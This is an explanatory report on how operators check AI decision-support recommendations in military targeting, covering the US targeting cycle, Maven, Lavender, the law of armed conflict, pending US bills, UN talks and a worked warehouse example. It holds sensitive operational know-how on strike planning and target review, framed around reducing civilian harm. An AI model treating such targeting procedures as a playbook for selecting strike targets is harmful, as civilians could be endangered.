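# How operators check AI targeting recommendations: protocols for critical assessment and for legal, strategic and humanitarian review

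## How AI target recommendations reach the people who approve them

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, and with what means, to reach a commander's objectives. The United States, Israel and Ukraine, among others, now use AI decision-support systems for parts of this process. These systems propose or rank targets or courses of action, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes targets without further human action once someone switches it on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that this difference matters for safety, because a decision-support system that mistakes a civilian for a fighter harms nobody unless a person believes the output and acts on it.

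Armed forces rely on people to catch errors in AI target recommendations. A review protocol organises this work through a fixed set of questions, checks and sign-offs that a recommendation must pass, and which can stop or delay it. How much a protocol can achieve depends on who handles a target before a strike and what information they have when they approve it.

### From raw data to weapon release

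*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. The cycle would apply, for example, to a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a village.

The commander, who has the authority to order an attack and is responsible for it, first decides which kinds of target matter and what counts as identifying one. A drone might then film what looks like a launcher. An intelligence analyst examines the footage, or these days the label that software has put on it, and judges whether the object is a launcher. If it is, a targeteer, a specialist who builds the case for attack, assembles a folder on what the launcher does for the enemy, exactly where it stands and what damage would disable it. Intelligence agencies can object, for instance if listening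 to the crew would be more useful than attacking the launcher.

Next, staff match the launcher with a weapon and estimate collateral damage, using a stepwise method for predicting civilian harm from a given weapon at a given place. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander then approves, amends or rejects the list of targets. Under the manual, casualty estimates alone cannot determine the decision, and if the expected harm exceeds the regional command's threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president. After approval, the crew that will launch the weapon receives a tasking order and plans the mission in detail. Before the weapon is released, someone has to confirm that the launcher is still at the location given in the folder.

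The "operator" in this chain is whoever receives the system's output and examines it before it goes to the person who authorises the attack. That is the analyst for the label on the drone footage, and more likely the targeteer for a proposed weapon. Most of the work happens well before the commander is involved. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, a protocol that examines only the final approval comes after most of the opportunities for error.

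The launcher could go through this process at two quite different speeds, depending on whether there is time to plan. Staff choose and prepare deliberate targets in advance, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too.

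For a dynamic target, staff work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means locating the object and positively identifying it. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check restrictions and weigh risks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail, so a target counts as ready once the intelligence on it is enough to meet the operational and legal requirements. This leaves much to the judgment of hurried and often junior staff. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, authority over most of them will have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. For deliberate targets, the folders can go out of date; preliminary findings on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 pointed to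 outdated intelligence.

### What Maven Smart System puts on the screen

Maven Smart System is the main American example. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and builds the present platform. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, including reserves, in October 2026.

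*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account of how Maven works. The user works on a map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such platforms combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, describes it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as a Google Earth for war, with white dots that show an object's coordinates, its elevation and whether it is friend or foe. Computer-vision models search live video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time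 to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The order must still reach the people who fire. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise run by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that helped to develop Maven. The corps sent targets to an artillery brigade's fire-control system in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds. The corps sent another target through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina. The corps also showed that it could run a sensitive-target review, the kind that goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president, within two hours.

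Operators examine widely varying kinds of output. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the outputs of AI targeting systems into description, prediction and prescription. An operator can check a description against the facts, but a recommendation also depends on goals and weightings that someone chose earlier.

The yellow box around the launcher means only that this patch of the image resembles the things people labelled as launchers in the training data. It does not show who controls the vehicle, whether it works, who is in the house beside it or whether the image is still current. A detection can also be less specific than it looks. Manson recounts that in an early phase of the project, Microsoft found finer categories too hard and fell back on two, people and vehicles, which do not distinguish a fighter from a child.

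Sources disagree about how often the boxes are right. Military Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. According to those figures, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Around the same time, the director of the agency that supplied the models claimed that they matched or exceeded human performance. Both claims predate the 2026 models, which are probably better, so neither is a good guide to the error rate an operator faces now.

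Detection software commonly attaches a confidence score, a number that indicates how strongly the model's output supports its label. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about ninety of every hundred detections scored at 90 percent are correct. Calibration can fail badly when conditions differ from those in training. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while its confidence stood at 90 percent. The general who disclosed this blamed the training data. Even a well-calibrated score for the launcher would indicate only how likely it is to be a launcher, not whether anyone may lawfully strike it.

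Ranking targets is a form of prescription. Maven has used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance, according to Military Times. (In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits on the model's use, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it within six months, so another model may now do this work.) The top-ranked target scores best on the criteria in use, assuming its database entry is correct, so a shed wrongly recorded as a command post can rank very high. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the order also influences which potential targets the user looks at in the first place.

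The weapon match depends on even more assumptions. The software proposes a particular aircraft for the launcher because that aircraft compares well on criteria such as time, distance and fuel. The target's identity is an input to that calculation, so the match adds no evidence that the identification is correct. A good match on those criteria is not a collateral damage estimation either.

The last item is a drafted legal justification, which Military Times reports that Maven produces for each strike. CSIS describes the language-model tools in some detail but does not mention these drafts, so the claim deserves some caution. If such drafts exist, they show that someone could argue from the facts in the system that the strike is lawful, but they do not establish those facts. A draft based on an outdated record would read just as well as one based on a current record. A less obvious drawback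 is that a lawyer who starts with a finished argument for the strike has to go looking for the argument against it.

All five outputs can appear on one screen and agree with each other because they come from a single detection. In that case, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the detection itself. To corroborate the recommendation, an operator needs evidence about the target that does not come from the data or system behind it.

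### How fast the process now runs

Most of the published figures on tempo come from people who built, bought or run the software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that Maven had helped to cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In the same statement, he described targeting timelines as shrinking "from days into seconds". The first figure presumably covers coordination between headquarters and the second a single step in the process, but he does not define the start or end point of either measurement. His office runs Maven, and he was arguing for its expansion.

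The best-known figure comes from the US government, which announced that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, beginning on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped to strike these targets and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Manson cautions that the number is not due to AI alone. Tollast and colleagues add that strikes on this scale were possible only because the data behind them had been accumulating for decades. Many of the first day's targets were therefore probably deliberate ones with folders already on file. The later totals fit that reading. Terrill reports that officials counted more than 2,000 targets after 96 hours, so about half of the first four days' targets were struck on the first day. The first-day figure is good evidence of how fast the force could strike, but much weaker evidence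 of how fast anyone could find and check a new target.

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Processing a target is not the same as striking it, but every one that goes forward needs somebody's attention.

AI targeting systems can also save staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps did so in exercises against practice targets, where a wrong choice kills no one. Probasco's research team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development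 exercise. She deliberately left out operational details because the system was in use, so readers cannot tell whether "performance" takes mistakes into account. Army leaders hoped to go further and reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, sensibly counting the dismissal of a target as a decision.

The ambition extends beyond the United States. Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, and a British planning slide with the principle "automation by default, human by exception". None of these figures shows how many targets people approved but should not have.

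### Two ways to get it wrong

Automation bias means following machine advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it, and was soon clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This shows a habit of accepting recommendations without scrutiny, but not automation bias itself, since nobody says that any of those targets was wrong. It would have been automation bias if the software had drawn a box around what was plainly a tractor and he had accepted it like the rest.

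Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects machine advice that is right. For example, the same man, in his sceptical weeks, might see the software label a water tank as a missile launcher and then dismiss the next alert without checking it properly. If that alert is correct, the launcher could fire on his own side that evening.

A working protocol reduces wrong approvals without causing many wrong rejections. An army would have no use for one that replaced the first error with the second, and soldiers would soon find a way around it. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and an operator without a protocol approves them all. A good protocol might lead the operator to reject 15 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. A bad one might only make the operator warier, leading to 19 more or less random rejections, on average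 about 4 of them wrong recommendations and 15 right. Both protocols lead to 19 rejections, so counting only rejections would not show which was better.

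## What law and policy require before a strike

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan or decide on attacks. Whether they have met those duties depends largely on the steps they took to identify the target before the attack. The law sets no maximum error rate for attacks, and approving a wrong target is not automatically unlawful.

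### The rules on targets

Most of the written law on targeting is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature. A school normally meets it only if fighters are using it or intend to, and stops meeting it once they have left for good. A target record that correctly lists a school as a military objective can therefore be wrong a few months later.

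Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a school, a house or a place of worship is in military use to presume that it is not. Article 50 likewise requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. An operator whose software labels a building a command post with 80 percent confidence has some doubt, but neither article sets a threshold for how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

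The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty does not specify how to weigh one against the other, so researchers have run experiments on how people do it.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack they expect to be disproportionate. Anyone in a position to stop an attack must do so if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Software that ranks targets by strategic importance alone doesn't make this comparison, so a person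 has to. For the launcher at the edge of the village, these precautions might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting until the truck drives off.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, still binds states outside the treaty. The United States and Israel accept the core of distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom, though not all of the treaty's wording. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Israel Law Review, 2025), Wolf considers the duty to verify targets probably customary too, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

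The presumption in case of doubt has been more contentious. Until 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The July 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. American operators now start from a presumption much closer to the treaty's.

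### "Feasible" and the reasonable commander

The duty to do everything feasible requires less than everything possible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the usual definition, from a 1996 treaty on mines, which describes feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a launcher is about to fire, a quick look through a second sensor may be all that is feasible, but operators have time for much more when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years.

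Wolf reads the definition to mean that a check is feasible when the civilian lives it saves outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or missed real targets. For example, a check might halve the number of civilians whom a system wrongly proposes as targets. If 20% of proposals are wrong, the check removes 100 errors per 1,000 proposals. If 1% are wrong, it removes 5. The law could therefore require the same delay in the first case but not the second.

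Wolf's comparison of a further check's drawbacks with its benefits is more precise than the definition it comes from. "Practically possible" could equally mean that an army must make every check it can unless the burden is severe. The comparison also requires an error rate, so Wolf lists measuring that rate as the first precaution an army can take when choosing the features a system uses to recognise targets. An army that has never measured it cannot credibly claim that the drawbacks of a further check outweigh the benefits.

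Courts assess a commander's decision on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had acted on the situation as it appeared to him. Soviet troops seemed to be close behind, although they were not. In 2003 the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

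This standard protects a commander who made a reasonable mistake, but not one who avoided learning the facts. Wolf quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal as saying that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. A commander who approves a strike relying on a 90 percent confidence score from software that nobody has tested in that terrain would have trouble showing that he made reasonable use of his information.

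Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that an operator who cannot see that the system's inferences are unreliable cannot comply with distinction or proportionality, and that using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate breaks the rules even if no civilian is harmed. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist. Its point about unpredictable effects is sound, but its conclusion about operators seems too strong, because commanders have always acted on reports from informants and intercepts that they could not check personally. However, they usually had some record of how often a source had been right, and there may be no such record for a newly fielded model.

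### How a civilian gets onto the target list

Wolf divides target verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. He is concerned about false positives, in which the process treats a civilian or civilian object as a target.

Legal qualification is the decision about which people or things an army may attack, often as a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group. A false positive at this stage is a mistake of law. If staff wrongly decide that every employee of a ministry is a lawful target, software that identifies each clerk correctly will still produce wrong results, and checking the clerks' identities will not reveal the mistake. Wolf sees few signs that states use AI for this decision. Military Times reports that Maven drafts legal justifications, however, and if so, that is a step towards it.

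Classification means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to the class. Sometimes a system can detect the fact that makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to go with membership. A uniform is a good proxy, but fighters who hide among civilians don't wear one, so a system has to combine many weak signs, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, and one who shows nine has perhaps a 75 or 80 percent chance. The people who show these signs but aren't fighters are false positives, even though the software has worked as designed.

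Somebody then has to choose a cut-off. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 percent of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. A cut-off that requires every sign would miss the other half, and loosening it would catch more fighters but also more civilians. Choosing the cut-off is a military and legal decision, although it may look like a software setting on the screen.

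The size of the searched population also matters, and a false positive rate alone can obscure its effect. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A system that finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians would produce 18,000 correct names and 9,800 wrong ones, so about 35 percent of the people on the list would be civilians. An officer who knew only the 1 percent false positive rate might well expect far fewer civilians on the list.

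Wolf says an operator can catch these errors by looking at some of the same data and asking whether the result seems right, or by applying a test that the software has not used. He illustrates the second method with Lavender, the system that Israel reportedly used to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, operators checked only that the proposed target was male. Others dispute the report, and Wolf uses it as an example without vouching for it. Such a check is quick and adds a test the software has not used, but it cannot catch cases where the system wrongly identifies a man as a militant.

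At the identification and location stage, a strike may hit the wrong person even if the name on the list is correct. If the system locates a fighter by his phone, it can report that he has come home when he has lent the phone to his brother. Objects can also be misidentified, as in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its planners had mistaken it for a different building.

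Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage, because otherwise the law would allow attackers to qualify a target carefully and then identify it carelessly. In his example, lawyers properly clear a factory for attack, but pilots confuse it with neighbouring civilian buildings because they have orders to fly very high for their own safety. The argument is convincing, and it means that many of the required precautions are the responsibility of people the operator never meets, including those who choose the features and set the cut-off.

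### Whether speed excuses a missed check

The main legal dispute about AI targeting concerns time. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but says the concept is "not infinitely elastic". If a party chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time for verification, it cannot then use lack of time as a defense.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual assesses decisions by good faith and by the information available in the circumstances at the time, which directs attention to the moment of approval. Wolf counts a lower number of targets per operator as a military disadvantage, so an army could also use his method to argue for faster review, though he does not defend haste himself.

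In many cases the two approaches lead to the same answer. If a weapons store will still be there tomorrow, the attacker loses almost nothing by checking for another hour, so the check is feasible however fast the software proposed the target. If a launcher is raising its missile, the enemy's action limits the time available, and both approaches would allow a shorter check. They give different answers in cases such as the opening night of an air campaign, when a commander wants to hit 1,000 targets before the defenders can move. Speed is a real advantage there, but the time pressure comes entirely from the attacker's own plan.

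A narrower version of the Human Rights Watch position is easier to defend. It considers what was feasible when someone chose the tempo of the attack, as well as when someone approved the target. If self-imposed time pressure could never count, almost all surprise attacks would be unlawful, which states have never accepted. Whoever set the date and the length of the target list could have added reviewers or dropped the targets with the least supporting information. Article 57 supports this reading because it covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Time pressure would be a weak defense for the first day of strikes on Iran, since much of the data had been accumulating for years. But no court appears to have ruled on the point, and Human Rights Watch supports it with a law journal article, so it is a good argument but not yet a settled rule. One way to apply it would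 be to set a minimum decision time.

Another defence of fast targeting is that AI improves verification. The Yugoslavia tribunal also said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If software spots civilians whom analysts miss, failing to use it could breach that duty. Wolf rightly sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must produce more false positives than one that does not. But showing that AI improves verification requires comparing methods with and without it on the same task in the same conditions, and the public figures on Maven conflict.

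AI can make targeting more accurate and still lead to more civilian deaths if it also increases the number of strikes. An army that makes 100 strikes with a 10 percent error rate hits 10 wrong targets. If AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the army hits 50. The duty to verify targets applies to each attack separately, so each of the 1,000 strikes could satisfy it. Only Article 57's general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations covers the total harm, and that duty is vague.

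Israel responded to the reports about Lavender by saying that the system must be judged as part of a whole process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. If so, the software only supplies leads, and most of the legal objection no longer applies. Verifying more leads in this way would, however, require more reviewers or more time. Human Rights Watch repeats +972 Magazine's report that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name. If that figure is accurate, the officers did not do the verification on which Israel's defence depends.

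### American policy and the bills in Congress

Governments have supplemented these rules with policies, most of which are not binding. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It says states should conduct legal reviews, test systems throughout their life, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses and keep the ability to switch a system off. It also says people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration does not require a second source, a minimum review time or a written record, so an army could claim to comply after giving its staff only brief training. Human Rights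 Watch objects to the language of "responsibility", which it fears will blur duties that states already have.

The Pentagon's central text is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase lacks a clear definition. The directive's special high-level review is meant for autonomous weapons, so it mostly doesn't apply to a platform on which a person picks each target. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. No new version appears to have come out by early December.

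Congress is also working on rules, and those most likely to become law are in the defence authorisation bill for 2027, because Congress passes such a bill every year. According to Liang, the Senate committee's version would write the human-judgment requirement into law, require the Pentagon to keep records of target selection data and logic, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could be the most useful of these measures, since an error caught in review is a near miss, and the public almost never hears of one. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive, and would leave it more discretion.

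Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, apparently from November 2026, reports that negotiators were still working on a joint text. The Senate's AI provisions may not survive, but if they are dropped, they may well return, because they largely follow a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee after the Democrats' victories in the November elections.

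Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act (U.S. Senate, *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*) is more detailed about records. They would have to cover target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for others to review an engagement afterwards. The legal test depends on what the commander knew at the time, which is very hard to reconstruct without a record, though records alone would not stop a bad strike. The bill would also make a designated commander accountable for every engagement, however much AI had contributed, and give operators near-real-time feedback on the quality of the data behind the AI's output. That feedback might let an operator see that a building's entry was eight years old.

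The HALO Act would apply to weapon systems that use AI for tasks such as recommending or prioritising targets. Whether a planning platform such as Maven counts as a weapon system is open to argument. The bill would not require senior officials to review a system in advance if it cannot attack on its own.

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to prescribing a check. It covers any use of force involving an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", except missile defence. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

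The phrase "not exclusively generated" is loose enough to admit an AI detection to which an analyst has added a sentence. The bill also does not require the second source to be independent of the first, though it would be better if it did. If a person wrongly recorded a shed as a command post years ago, and the software later recommended the shed as a target because of that record, the record would count as the human-made source. One valuable provision would require the Pentagon to report to Congress within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

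The published texts of the HALO Act and Beyer's bill show only that they were introduced and referred to committee. Both will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### The UN talks of autumn 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been the main UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 its expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible future instrument. The elements concern systems that can select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", which seems to exclude software whose proposals a person must approve. However, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so analysis software that feeds an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and need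 a legal review.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted stricter terms. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It proposed this limit because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The same reasoning applies to AI targeting recommendations, and suggests that targets that are military only because of how they are used need the most recent checks. The lawyers Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl addressed AI decision support on the ICRC's law blog in 2024, and argued that AI should support human decision-makers and not replace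 them.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a negotiating draft by the expert group, included a clause under which states would take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause and asked states to discuss at what points in a weapon's use the risk would arise. It is unclear whether the final report kept the clause. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what negotiators cut from the report, including the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that the ICRC had urged them to keep, but does not mention automation bias.

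Even if the clause survived, it is not legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus at the final session on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to human judgment and control set no standard beyond existing law. The states then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, more than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, Russia obstructed the talks and the United States did not support binding rules. The states agreed only to keep working on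 a possible instrument until 2028, without committing to make it binding.

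## The steps of a review, worked through on one recommendation

No armed force appears to have published a complete protocol for reviewing AI target recommendations, though some may have classified ones. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, recommended that Canada write new doctrine for military AI or revise its existing doctrine. Canada was then helping to lead international talks on accountability for these systems.

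Parts of a protocol are public, however. The most detailed is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a version dated July 2024, so some of the rules may have changed. France has published doctrine on the same subject, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

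Most advice specific to AI comes from outside the armed forces. Sources include the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the lawyers Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's blog, and *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* by the legal researcher Kwik (2025). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former officers to describe American practice for the last check before a strike.

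The table joins these parts into one sequence. It is an illustration, not a procedure that any armed force has in force.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Decide how much time there is and what a mistake would cost | ICRC |
| List what the output rests on and how old each input is | Joint Chiefs of Staff, for the age of images |
| Seek an independent source | ICRC; Zhou and Greipl |
| Ask what an innocent site would look like | The STEP method for training officers to question their own assessments |
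| Check the no-strike list and civilian presence | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Estimate collateral damage | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Take legal advice | The US joint targeting manual |
| Ask whether a higher authority must decide | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approve, reject or defer | The US joint targeting manual, with "defer" added |
| Record the reasons | Kwik |
| Check again just before release | Joint Chiefs of Staff; Albergotti |

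The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI decision-support system proposes a strike on a warehouse in a town. It labels the building a munitions store with a confidence of 0.87 and suggests a guided bomb. A foreign aid organisation runs a clinic 25 metres away. The newest satellite image is 14 months old.

### Time, inputs and a second source

Before studying the evidence, the operator works out how long the decision can wait. The warehouse will stay where it is, but its contents could be moved. If the system is right, a two-day delay might let a few lorryloads of munitions reach the front. If it is wrong, a strike could kill warehouse workers and patients for no military gain. Nothing suggests that the stock is about to move, so the operator plans for two days of checking. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

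The operator then opens the material behind the recommendation and finds the satellite image, a three-year-old database entry that lists the building as army property, and a language model's summary of both. These count as two sources, because the summary adds no evidence. Labelling helps the operator recognise such summaries. According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the US geospatial intelligence agency puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products.

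The image is 14 months old, which is too old by American standards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want images for collateral damage estimation to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the force commander grants a waiver because nothing suggests that the area has changed. The strike may still go ahead, but an analyst who cannot get a newer image must tell the commander about the added risk, and the commander must decide whether to accept it. A stricter protocol would stop the recommendation here until someone had taken a new image.

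Reviewers need to treat the 0.87 with equal care, because the probability it implies depends on how common weapons stores are. Suppose the developers tested the model on images in which half of the warehouses held weapons, and 87 percent of the buildings with this score were weapons stores. The odds were even to begin with, so the score raised them to about 6.7 to 1. In the town, perhaps only one warehouse in fifty holds weapons. The same score then gives odds of about 1 to 7, or a probability of 12 percent, even if the model responds to each kind of building exactly as it did in the test. The database entry might justify a starting figure higher than one in fifty, but someone would have to defend that figure.

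An independent source could change the 12 percent estimate a lot. If the source is five times as likely to report weapons at a real store as at an ordinary warehouse, a report of weapons would raise the estimate to about 41 percent. Running a second model on the same old image would add much less, because both models could make the same mistake. A new image labelled by the same software would be current, but the software could still mislabel it. The operator therefore asks for a new image and two days of drone footage, and has an analyst examine them without seeing the system's label.

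The ICRC argues that a commander who relies only on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information.

### What an innocent warehouse would look like

While waiting, the operator lists the details in the old image that seemed to support the label: a high fence, a guard at the gate and lorries that arrive after dark. A medical wholesaler that supplies the clinic might have all three, because drugs attract thieves and drivers in a war zone may well prefer to travel at night. The evidence therefore fits a munitions store but does not rule out a medical wholesaler.

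Operators are less likely to treat every lorry as confirmation if they write down, before the footage arrives, what would distinguish munitions from medical supplies. Soldiers unloading crates, or earth banks built to contain an explosion, would point to munitions, while clinic staff walking in and out would point to medical supplies.

A red team can do this job better than the person who built the file. Its members look for the best innocent explanation and check whether the file's author has counted any evidence twice. They should ideally start from the raw material, without seeing the score, and report to someone who doesn't depend on the number of targets approved. But a red team can argue only from the material it has. If nobody has collected anything for 14 months, it can point out the gap but can't supply the missing information.

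Comparing old and new images is one of the simplest ways to fill a gap in the information about a target. Before the strike on the school in Minab, satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned a school on the site. Albergotti reports that reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

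### The no-strike list and the people nearby

A no-strike list is a register of protected sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the most sensitive ones in Category I, which includes clinics, schools, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes homes, markets and most power stations. The clinic is in Category I, so nobody may target it. The listing does not prohibit a strike on the warehouse next door, but it requires staff to take the clinic into account.

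The operator checks both buildings and finds that the warehouse isn't listed, which is weak evidence that it is military. The instruction warns of database errors such as wrong category codes, mismatched names and coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. It also tells analysts to search images for protected sites missing from the list.

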